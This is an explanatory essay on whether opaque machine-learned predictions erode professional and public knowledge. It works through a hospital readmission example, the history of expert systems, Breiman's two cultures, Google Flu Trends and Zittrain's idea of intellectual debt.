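# Whether uninterpretable machine-learned correlations erode public and professional knowledge, and the case for intelligible models

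## What an uninterpretable correlation is, and whose knowledge is at stake

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. The resulting rule, called a model, is a formula that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients will come back, and courts use them to estimate which defendants the police will arrest again. Some models fit on an index card, but others contain millions of numbers, and even computer scientists struggle to explain their outputs, as Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*. Such models are usually called opaque, meaning that their users cannot tell how or why the inputs lead to the outputs.

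Opaque models often predict well, so people rely on them. Critics argue that a profession that relies on answers it cannot explain will come to know less. The law scholar Jonathan Zittrain named this shortfall intellectual debt. Defenders reply that a model with a good record on new cases deserves belief even if no one can interpret it, or that researchers can extract the knowledge from it later.

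### One hospital, two models

When a hospital discharges a patient, it wants to know how likely the patient is to return within thirty days. Its nurses have a five-item points score for this.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrived through the emergency department | 2 |
| Stayed more than seven days | 2 |
| Two or more other hospital stays in the past year | 3 |
| Has heart failure | 2 |
| Goes home with ten or more medicines | 1 |

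A patient whose total is six or more gets a home visit. The hospital also owns a neural network that takes 400 facts from the electronic record and returns a probability. If the probability is above 0.25, the patient gets the visit.

The hospital's two models have the same predictive accuracy, which is how often, or how closely, a model's outputs match the true outcomes in cases not used to build it. The usual measure for this task is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. In this example, both models have an AUC of 0.70.

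Ties like this occur in real hospitals. *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (Sharma, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on 5,371 admissions in Adelaide. The LACE index, a points score based on length of stay, type of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits, had an AUC of 0.61. A neural network given 32 variables had an AUC of 0.60.

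Other networks have done better. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of about 0.80 for NYUTron, a network trained on doctors' notes, 5.36% above a model using LACE's four inputs. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.770 for Comet, a network trained on the records of 118 million patients, against 0.717 for the best model built for readmission alone. Neither team tested its network against a points score as a nurse would use one, and both networks had far more information than a five-item score uses. The example still assumes equal accuracy, to separate the question of knowledge from the question of which method predicts better.

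### From examples to a formula

To build either model, the hospital's analysts start with past patients whose outcomes they know. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure for networks. A network is a chain of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The first weights, and so the first predictions, are little more than guesses. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the known outcomes. With squared loss, a prediction of 0.2 for a patient who did come back has a loss of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The learning algorithm then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average loss, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions.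 If the prediction for the same patient rises to 0.25, the loss for that patient falls to 0.5625. The algorithm repeats this step many times.

The points score comes from a similar but simpler process. An analyst fits a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a few inputs into a number between 0 and 1, then rounds the weights to whole points.

The analysts then test each model on patients they kept out of the training data, because a large network can nearly memorise its examples. In *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients*, a network had an AUC of 0.990 on the training patients but 0.683 on the validation patients. The AUC for logistic regression fell only from 0.711 to 0.708.

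The analysts never have to know why patients come back. The model can use any regularity that lowers the loss, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that nothing guarantees that such associations reflect causes. For example, a patient gets one point for taking ten or more medicines, and very ill people both take many medicines and return to hospital. A doctor who cancelled two prescriptions to get a patient under ten would lower the total by one and might do harm. The correlation helps the hospital decide whom to visit, but it is a poor guide to what to change, and it may fail once the conditions behind it shift. These problems remain even when people can read the model's weights. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

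An uninterpretable correlation, then, is a regularity that holds well enough to predict with and that no person can state.

### Why seeing every weight is not enough

Suppose the network's 400 inputs feed 1,000 units, which feed another 1,000, which feed one output. That makes 400,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 1,401,000 weights, and the hospital could print them all. A nurse doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about sixteen days to work out one patient's figure. She would get the same number as the computer, but she still wouldn't have a reason for it.

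Volume is only part of the trouble. In the points score, one number belongs to heart failure and it means the same for every patient. In the network, heart failure enters through 1,000 different weights, each unit mixes it with 399 other facts, and the effect of each mixture depends on the rest. No weight need stand for anything that has a name. (NYUTron has 109 million parameters and the largest Comet model a billion.)

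Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. He warns against applying that label by model type, because a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees for the same reason. An interpretable model is therefore one that a person can read in full, whatever its type. Intelligibility is the degree to which the people concerned can follow, check and restate how a model reaches its outputs.

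In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or institution hides how its system works. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code or statistics. The third is a mismatch between how these systems optimise, over a huge number of dimensions at once, and how people reason, in a few steps using named concepts. Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy, and a statistics course helps with the lack of training, but neither removes the mismatch.

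Stein and Raidl extend the point to the people who build networks. Designers with full access to the training process may still not understand how it reached its result, because the result is sensitive to the starting weights and the data, and because each adjustment affects the next. Networks learn through these same properties, so Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible. They argue by analogy with complex systems in nature, and their argument leaves open how much understanding researchers can recover.

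### What a nurse can do with each model

A 74-year-old man with heart failure came in through the emergency department and stayed eight days. He had one other hospital stay in the past year and is going home with eleven medicines. The nurse adds 2, 2, 2 and 1 to get 7, and books a home visit. The network outputs 0.31, which leads to the same visit.

If she knows that he was fit to leave on day five and spent three days waiting for a ramp at his front door, she can argue that the two points for a long stay shouldn't count, which would leave him with five points and no visit. She may be wrong, because the points reflect an average over all long stays, including delayed ones, and a man who needs a ramp might be more likely to return. But her colleagues know the disagreement is about those two points, and an analyst can settle it by looking up what happened to other patients with delayed discharges.

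With the network, she could change the recorded stay from eight days to five and run it again. If it returned 0.27, she would know the effect of one change for one man, but she could not tell whether the delay also enters through some of the other 399 inputs. Rudin (2018) argues more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a person knows something that is not in the database, an opaque model gives little help in judging how far that knowledge should raise or lower the estimate.

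The score and the network differ just as much in what a nurse can teach. A new colleague can learn the score in ten minutes and will then know five things to look for at any bedside. Scores of this kind also work well in new settings. *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions* describes one, the HOSPITAL score, that researchers have validated in nearly 200,000 patients across five countries. The nurse can teach only where the network's number appears on the screen and what to do when it is above 0.25.

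Then the hospital starts treating mild heart failure at home. The heart failure patients it still admits are the sicker ones, so two points may be too few. A nurse who knows the items can suspect on the day the policy begins that the heart failure item is scored too low. For the network, the first warning may come from an audit months later, once enough outcomes are in to show a fall in accuracy. The readable score still needs audits too, because they would catch changes in either model that no nurse would think of.

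A readable model can still be mediocre, even if ward staff can compute, dispute and teach its score. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* (Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a high LACE score identified only about a quarter of the patients who were readmitted.

### Explanations added afterwards

The hospital might keep its network and attach a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of an output produced afterwards. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes such a system. For each patient above the threshold, staff see a risk figure and a chart made with SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the difference between the patient's figure and the average. They also get suggestions, such as referral to a kidney specialist if the main contributor is raised creatinine,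 a sign of poor kidney function.

Rudin objects that a separate explanation can never match its model completely, because if it did, it would be the model and the hospital could discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the nurse cannot tell which time. SHAP technically avoids this objection because its contributions add up to the model's output. But the chart doesn't show how the inputs work together, so the nurse cannot use it to predict what the network will do with the next patient. The kidney referral also goes beyond the evidence. The chart identifies what raised the figure, but fitting the model did not test causes, so the chart cannot show whether treating the kidneys would keep the patient at home.

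Lipton is more lenient, arguing that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without revealing any mechanism and that people explain their own decisions in much the same way.

This quarrel stems from the difference between prediction and understanding. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, a network that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies people in believing its next prediction. Whether the network helps anyone understand how proteins fold is a separate question. The understanding that matters on the ward is the ability to say why patients come back and what would happen if something were different.

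### Whose knowledge, and three ways to lose it

Professional knowledge is what the members of an occupation can do, explain, teach and dispute among themselves. A nurse need not know why earlier stays carry three points, so long as she can ask an analyst who does. Koskinen (2023) argues that science manages this kind of dependence through trust between responsible agents, under collective and institutional control. An AI application is not a responsible agent, so scientists who rely on an opaque one do so blindly.

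Public knowledge is knowledge that anyone affected can learn, check and contest. If the hospital prints its score in a leaflet, a patient who gets no home visit can count the points and complain that the hospital missed two stays elsewhere. If the hospital keeps the score in a staff manual, only the nurses have this knowledge.

Either kind of knowledge can go missing for three reasons, which need different remedies.

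Complexity is the case of the printed weights. The hospital has disclosed everything, and nobody is the wiser.

Secrecy can make even a five-item score opaque. If a company sold the score without revealing how it works, the nurse would enter five answers and see only a red or green light. She would understand as little as she would with the network, but the company could fix that by publishing a one-page explanation. US courts use a proprietary formula called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, the formula doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that.

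The two causes can also occur together. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, tracked machine-learning methods across 4.9 million publications. From 2015 to 2021, the growth was in deep networks, which are hard to understand but could be trained and reported by researchers themselves. After 2022, growth shifted towards commercial language models, whose owners also withhold the weights and training data.

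People can lose a skill through disuse even when the model they rely on is intelligible. Suppose the record system adds up the open, printed score automatically for ten years. Nurses stop asking themselves who is likely to be readmitted, and when the system goes down they judge worse than their predecessors did. This fall in unaided performance is called deskilling, and the remedy is practice rather than disclosure, because the score is already open. The mathematician Terence Tao described a related loss in an interview quoted by the group blog Crooked Timber (2026), comparing AI tools to a helicopter that drops people at their destination, so that they miss the benefits of the journey. The size of the loss depends on how much skill there was to begin with. For predicting readmission there may have been little, since *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention* reports that clinicians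 were already poor at identifying high-risk patients.

Different parts of this question need different kinds of evidence. Historical records can show when a field began to accept prediction without explanation, a change that the statistician Leo Breiman described as a contest between two cultures. Philosophical analysis clarifies what a person can claim to know on the basis of an opaque model. Economic models show what would happen to a community's stock of knowledge under certain assumptions, and are only as good as those assumptions. Someone who observes a ward for a year can find out whether nurses dispute the score or click past it, but will have trouble isolating the cause. An experiment could isolate it by giving some nurses the score and others the network, taking both away, and measuring how well each group judges alone. Comparisons between models test the assumption that they are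 equally accurate. Attempts to extract knowledge from trained networks test whether complex models can be made intelligible. Surveys and testimony record what practitioners believe is happening to them, but those beliefs may be wrong. Court cases show whether a person harmed by a prediction can obtain the reasons for it, and are most informative about secrecy.

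## The historical record: how prediction was separated from explanation

The first programs to give expert medical advice reasoned with rules that people had written, so they could offer explanations from the start. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It held several hundred if–then rules. One was roughly "If the patient has a bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is fairly good evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that they are *Bacteroides*." When the program requested a fact, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After it gave a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. Ireson-Paine (2024), in *The Importance of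 Explainability*, quotes a lecturer's list of questions that most expert systems could answer, including why the program ignored a given fact.

MYCIN also gave good advice. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists judge treatments for ten meningitis cases. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five human specialists.

Computer scientists called such programs expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined them by two features, expert-level performance and an explicit representation of knowledge. The British computer scientist Donald Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, also required an expert system to justify its decisions on demand, in terms the human expert could relate to. A program that made good decisions but couldn't justify them this way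 might sell, but he classified it as something else, such as operations research.

Even a program that displays its rules can leave out the reasons for them. One MYCIN rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule didn't include that reason. William Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, recounts that he came to question whether a flat collection of if–then associations could support teaching, or whether anyone except the original author could revise it sensibly.

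### Michie's human window

Michie, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, worried about who would understand the machines that ran dangerous equipment. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1982), he used the phrase "human window" for the range within which people can follow a program's knowledge. A giant lookup table lies outside this window because nobody could memorise it, as does a program that searches millions of chess positions, because nobody could repeat the search. In a passage that Ireson-Paine quotes, Michie warned against letting computers fill nuclear control rooms and air traffic centres with "uncomprehended descriptions".

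*Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* (Muggleton and Michie, 1996) collected estimates that the brain can hold only about seven items in short-term memory and make only around 18 mental discriminations a second, give or take 30%. These limits stayed the same while computers got faster every year.

Expert systems were also hard to build. An engineer interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules, but Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh found that the more complex the skill, the less of it the specialist could put into words. Nearly ten years after the first demonstrations, Michie estimated that perhaps ten systems were earning money. Specialists were good at giving examples, however, since that is how they train apprentices. So Michie proposed that the computer learn rules from examples and that the specialist check that the rules made sense.

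This worked well in one early trial, in which researchers in Illinois wanted to diagnose 19 soybean diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, helped them write rules by hand, and on 376 new cases those rules were right 83% of the time. A program that learned its own rules from 307 diagnosed plants got all but one of the 376 right. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93%, then gave up trying to improve them further and adopted the machine's as his reference. Michie valued the machine's rules as a new codification of the subject that a pathologist could use without a computer.

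Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, had a learning program called ID3 that produced decision trees, in which the answer to each question determines the next question. He applied it to a chess endgame with king and rook against king and knight, where the task is to tell whether the knight's side is lost within three half-moves. Human masters can need half a minute to do this. Quinlan first worked out 49 features for describing a position. ID3 then took 34 seconds to produce an accurate tree from 715 examples, and the tree ran five times faster than the best program he could write himself. But a chess master who looked at the tree could not understand it. Michie called the result "a total blackout" and reported that colleagues had met the same problem in circuit-board testing and process control.

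That tree had 177 nodes, far fewer than the 1.4 million weights in the hospital's network, and could be printed on a few sheets of paper. It was still opaque, although people usually call trees interpretable, and it was built well before large neural networks. Michie's remedy was to break the problem into a hierarchy of small sub-problems and learn a rule for each. WILLARD, a thunderstorm forecaster built this way from about 140 examples, had thirty modules with one rule apiece and could produce a full explanation of its forecasts. The method requires someone who already knows how to divide up the problem.

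In 1988 Michie turned his demand into three increasingly strict criteria. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols that a person can read. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people, who must then perform better than they would after studying only the same data.

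The hospital's network meets the weak criterion. A program that had learned the points score from the records would meet the strong one. To test the ultra-strong criterion, the hospital would give one group of nurses the score and another group the old patient records, then have both judge new patients unaided. Muggleton and colleagues found no documented attempt at such a test before their own, which came some thirty years after Michie proposed the criterion.

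### How accuracy became the only measure

That delay seems to have arisen because measuring accuracy takes one line of code, while testing comprehension needs human participants and an agreed definition of what they should comprehend. Muggleton and colleagues think this is why definitions of machine learning in the 1990s dropped the second half of Michie's demand. They cite the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, in which a program learns if its performance on a task improves with experience. This is close to Michie's weak criterion and includes no stronger one.

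Meanwhile, writing rules by hand was proving too expensive. The CYC project in Texas set out to type in a vast store of common knowledge, and Muggleton and Michie judged that after ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars it had found no large industrial use. They were not neutral, since they were arguing for programs that learn readable rules. But they could cite a Siemens system with 30,000 rules, built in nine person-years using rule learning, which showed that a large body of readable knowledge was at least possible.

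The people who mined company databases also cared about understanding at first. In 1996 Usama Fayyad, Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro and Padhraic Smyth defined the aim of their field as finding patterns that were valid, new, useful and "ultimately understandable". In his 2018 essay *How We Became Instrumentalists*, the historian Matthew Jones traces how data mining came to be dominated by what he calls an instrumentalist standard, under which people judge a model by how well it predicts and leave aside whether it describes anything real. On his account, this standard developed from the 1950s onwards in parts of applied statistics, pattern recognition and database management that later merged into data science. This history makes it hard to attribute the change to neural networks or to any single manifesto.

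### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman nevertheless wrote a manifesto for prediction. He had left academic probability theory and worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. One consulting job was to determine from a chemical's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine, so that the US Environmental Protection Agency would not need a trained chemist for every sample. He built a decision tree from 1,500 possible yes–no questions, and it was right 95% of the time. When he described the method to a friend who was a prominent statistician, the friend first asked what model he had assumed for the data.

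In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures by how they treat the process that produces their data. Most statisticians, he wrote, begin by assuming that nature produces the data through a formula of a certain shape, plus noise. They estimate the numbers in the formula and draw conclusions from them. The second culture treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

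He objected that the first group's conclusions described their formula, and would be wrong about nature if the formula matched it poorly. The usual checks rarely revealed a poor match. In a simulation with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

Breiman also showed that the explanation a readable model gives may be a matter of chance. Given 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and generally many of those regressions fit within 1% of the best. Each implies that a different set of variables is important. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and researchers now call the collection of near-equal models a Rashomon set. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from an interpretable model,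 because a person can follow its reasoning perfectly while many other models that fit about as well support different explanations.

Breiman's alternative was the random forest, a method that grows many decision trees on slightly varied data and combines their predictions by vote. On printed-letter recognition, a single tree got 12.4% wrong and a forest 3.4%. On a diabetes dataset the gap was much smaller, 25.3% against 24.2%. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He concluded that simple models generally predict worse.

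Breiman's best example, a study of 155 hepatitis patients, complicates that lesson. Because 32 of the patients died, predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression on all 19 variables was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. The regression coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the important ones, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, more often than predicting survival for everyone. To find which variables mattered to the forest's predictions, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. This identified variables 12 and 17, which turned out to carry nearly the same information.

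Then he put variable 12 by itself into a logistic regression, and the error was 15.7%. That figure slightly understates the true error, because he had picked the variable using the same patients. The opaque forest model had led him to a one-variable formula that was more accurate than the full regression and misclassified about five more of the 155 patients than the forest did. Cynthia Rudin later based a general case for interpretable models on the claim that such formulas often exist.

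Breiman still wanted explanation, but he advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". That order allows a field to achieve accurate predictions and put off explaining them.

The journal printed replies, including one from David Cox, whose survival model Breiman had criticised as a default in medical journals. Cox conceded that a black box can be the better choice when future cases resemble past ones, as in short-term flood forecasting. Even then, he would monitor the predictor's stability and recalibrate it from time to time. But much prediction concerns changed conditions. Cox's examples were the future course of the human form of mad cow disease in Britain and the effect on American cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Past data address such questions only indirectly, and Cox thought that predicting the answers without some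 understanding of the underlying process became more and more tentative.

Bradley Efron doubted the comparisons. He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning the new ones. He also warned that complicated methods are harder to criticise. He accepted that the post office only needs addresses read correctly, but the doctor who gathered the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. For Efron, "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes". Two decades later, in *The Two Cultures*, Kass still found Breiman's observations important but his analysis wrong, because Breiman had treated one component of science as the whole.

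Bruce Hoadley's reply gets less attention and may be the most useful. He worked at Fair, Isaac, which had sold credit scores since the 1960s. Its engineers cared about prediction and assumed no formula for nature, so they belonged to Breiman's second culture. Yet they built their scores from readable items, such as how often in the past six months a customer had been more than two months behind on payments. They sifted thousands of these items, sorted customers into groups and gave each group its own scorecard. Judging a model by its predictions did not require making it unreadable. The two became linked later, as modelers turned to images, sound and text, for which nobody had a list of sensible items to start from.

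### From "correlation is enough" to Google Flu Trends

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued in a magazine essay, *The End of Theory*, that with enough data "correlation is enough", and that science could advance without models or mechanisms. The essay included no test of its own, and its main example was Google, which could match advertisements to pages and translate between languages without any theory of either. Anderson proposed to do without understanding, which Breiman had only ranked below prediction.

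Google supplied one within months when it launched Flu Trends that November. Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures after a delay of about two weeks, which Google hoped to eliminate. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the 45 terms that tracked them best.

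*The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014 by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani, examined what followed. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. From August 2011, a revised version overestimated flu levels in 100 weeks out of 108. By early 2013 it was predicting more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC recorded. Over the period tested, its average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from the CDC's out-of-date figures.

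They gave two main reasons. First, with 50 million candidate terms and so few data points, many terms will match by chance or because they share a season with flu. The developers had already thrown out searches about high-school basketball, also played in winter, but Lazer and colleagues still described the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector". Second, Google kept changing its search engine. When it began to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, people may have searched for flu more often without being any sicker. Cox had told black-box forecasters to watch for this instability.

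Flu Trends was a simple model, although people often cite it as proof that opaque models fail. It was a regression with a single input, the share of searches that matched the chosen terms. It was opaque because Google kept the 45 terms secret, so outsiders could not check it. Google's own staff could read every term, yet the overestimates went on for two years. A routine comparison with the previous month's CDC figures would have exposed the problem much sooner, without any insight into the model.

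The episode is strong evidence against Anderson's claim that correlation is enough. It is weaker evidence against using search data, because when Lazer and colleagues combined Flu Trends with the delayed CDC figures, the average error fell to 0.232, lower than with either source alone.

### Counting the methods

None of this slowed the turn to prediction. In 2012 a deep network won ImageNet, a photograph-labelling contest, with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Such large margins were persuasive, and researchers in other fields began to adopt the same tools.

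Méndez Isla and colleagues tried to measure how far the habit had spread, and reported their results in June 2026. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work, for publications from 1990 to 2025 that mentioned at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques in the title or abstract. They labelled each technique by its purpose. Linear and logistic regression went under inference, which means trying to understand a mechanism, while neural networks and large ensembles went under prediction.

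Regression's share of these publications has fallen since 2016, especially in the health, life and social sciences, including fields where researchers used to insist on interpretable models. Tools such as BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers adapt, came between the deep networks of the first wave (2015 to 2021) and the commercial models of the second (after 2022). With ChatGPT, researchers control only the prompt. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that Breiman's second culture has moved into disciplines that once belonged to the first.

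The broad direction of the change is believable, but its size is less certain. Over the whole period, logistic regression was the most common of the 255 terms, appearing in 11% of the publications, compared with 4% for deep learning. In the social sciences, regression held steady in a comparison of the years before and after 2015 but declined in the yearly figures.

One of the measures also exaggerates decline, if the team computed it as they describe. It compares the growth of a technique's share of machine-learning papers with the growth of the whole field's output. Suppose that in one year a field's total output grows by 5%, its machine-learning papers by 30% and its regression papers by 10%. Regression is growing faster than the field, but its share of the machine-learning papers has fallen by about 15%, so the measure puts it below average.

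Counting words in abstracts is an imperfect way to measure which methods researchers use. Authors advertise a new method in the abstract and leave a routine one for the methods section, so regression could appear in fewer abstracts even if researchers use it as much as ever. An article about students cheating with ChatGPT also counts towards the second wave, even if its author analysed the survey by hand.

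The labels are even rougher. The count classes a hospital's logistic regression as inference even if the hospital only wants to forecast readmissions. It classes a biologist's neural network as prediction even if the biologist then spends a year working out what it found. The data don't record what either of them understood. Breiman's original complaint was about researchers who ran a regression, never checked whether it fitted and believed the coefficients anyway, and their papers would all count as inference too.

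## The argument that answers without explanations leave a community knowing less

Doctors relied on treatments they couldn't explain long before statisticians argued about unexplained answers. The leaflet for modafinil, which keeps people awake, states that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Aspirin dates from 1897, but a full account of how it works came only in 1995. Zittrain based his argument about machine learning on such drugs, first in *The New Yorker* in 2019 and then in *Intellectual Debt* (2022).

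Zittrain points out that drug companies find many of their products by trial and error. They give substances to mice, test whatever helps on people, and leave the explanation for later. The missing explanation is an intellectual debt, a name that echoes technical debt, the programmers' term for the future work a hasty fix creates. Zittrain accepts that this debt can be worth taking on, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worries that machine learning spreads this way of working to almost every field at once, because training usually produces answers without a theory to explain them.

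A debt of this kind means only that some questions are still open. To conclude that a community ends up knowing less than it otherwise would, Zittrain also needs to show that explanations do something correct answers can't, and that people who have the answers stop looking for the explanations.

### What an explanation does that an answer cannot

One such job is to warn people about unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier identified it as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain thinks a system with some theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or would at least fail in ways people could anticipate. The classifier's high accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reveal this weakness. But the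 students were searching for inputs that would fail, so their result doesn't measure how often a model fails on unusual patients in ordinary practice.

Explanations also help when systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that two Amazon sellers were asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an unremarkable book on genetics. Every day one seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. The two rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27059) each day. At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million in 44 days.

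Neither seller needed machine learning for this, since each rule was one line long. The case shows that intelligible parts can combine to produce an absurd result, which is a problem with automation in general. Intelligibility did help with the diagnosis, because Eisen could work out both rules from the prices. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might not have learned why they rose.

Zittrain's comparison with drug interactions is stronger. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty make 190 pairs and over a million groups. Nobody can run that many trials, so doctors often discover a bad combination only after patients fall ill. A theory, unlike a list of correct answers, covers cases that nobody has tried. A pharmacologist who knows that one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down another can predict trouble without testing the pair.

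The claim that people will stop looking for explanations depends on who holds the answers. Zittrain expects the most useful data to belong to companies like Google and Facebook, which may be satisfied with any answer that works. If a company publishes neither its answers nor its model, the academics who would most like to explain them may not know that there is anything to explain. Funders who reward answers can also lead universities to settle for answers without explanations. Zittrain supports this forecast about incentives mainly by describing plausible motives. Economists have since modelled this kind of forecast formally.

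Aspirin doesn't fit that forecast well, because having a drug that worked gave researchers something to investigate. In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation, and the 1995 work showed how it blocks the enzyme that makes them.

### Knowledge that passes into machines

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler worried that people were losing knowledge they already had. Karl Marx had described how a craftsman's skill passes into a machine, leaving a worker who tends it. Stiegler called this proletarianisation. In *Automatic Society* (2015) and earlier books, he argued that it had spread from manual skill to everyday knowledge of how to live, and then to theoretical knowledge. One of his examples was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who told Congress in 2008 that the intellectual edifice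 behind modern risk management had collapsed. Stiegler concluded that even the people in charge of the financial system no longer understood it.

Zittrain's debtor has not yet learned something, whereas Stiegler's worker used to know it. Stiegler's account therefore covers deskilling, which Zittrain's metaphor misses.

Plato had a similar complaint about writing, which he feared would weaken memory, and Stiegler took from him the idea that one technology can be both poison and cure. Writing moved knowledge out of people's heads, but anyone who can read can get it back. Barry Jacobsen could likewise get knowledge from the soybean rules that a computer had learned by reading them. Nobody can read an opaque model that way, so Stiegler's argument supports making machines intelligible better than it supports rejecting them. Stiegler did not measure how much knowledge anyone had lost.

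In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) use the title phrase for talk that presents deep learning as both magical, because experts can't fully explain why it works, and authoritative, because it predicts so well. The sociologist Max Weber wrote that modern people believe they can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep networks work entirely by calculation, yet the computer scientist Stuart Russell has called their success "a kind of magic". Campolo and Crawford argue that such talk lets a model's makers take credit for its accuracy while escaping responsibility for its effects.

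Campolo and Crawford's most telling example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski at Stanford. A network turned each photograph from a dating site into 4,096 numbers, and a logistic regression used the numbers to guess whether the person was gay. It was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski suggested that the result was consistent with a disputed theory that hormones in the womb affect sexual orientation. Campolo and Crawford object that this used an uninterpretable correlation in place of evidence for a mechanism. Other researchers later pointed to make-up, glasses, beards and the angle at which people take selfies as possible explanations for the result.

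Zittrain treats an unexplained answer as a gap that a theory has yet to fill, but in the Stanford study people filled it at once with a theory that the model's results did not test. Andrews, a philosopher of science, criticises the related belief, shared by enthusiasts and some worried critics, that machine learning can free science from theory. In the Stanford study, for example, people had decided to use only white faces and to recognise two genders and two orientations.

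The claim that mystery protects the makers is harder to establish. Thomasen and Kellen (2025) repeat it in *Smoke & Mirrors*, with a focus on legal responsibility. But Campolo and Crawford's evidence is largely statements by researchers, some of whom were objecting to the mystery. When Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy, he was complaining that nobody understood why certain models worked.

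### Not noticing the loss

Scientists may also believe they understand something when they don't. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe four roles scientists imagine for AI: digesting the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing data too complex for people, and judging papers and grant proposals. Messeri and Crockett expect trust in these tools to produce three illusions. A scientist who can predict a phenomenon may think she can explain it. A field may think it is exploring every testable hypothesis when it is exploring only those suited to testing with AI. And researchers may think a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its makers' views.

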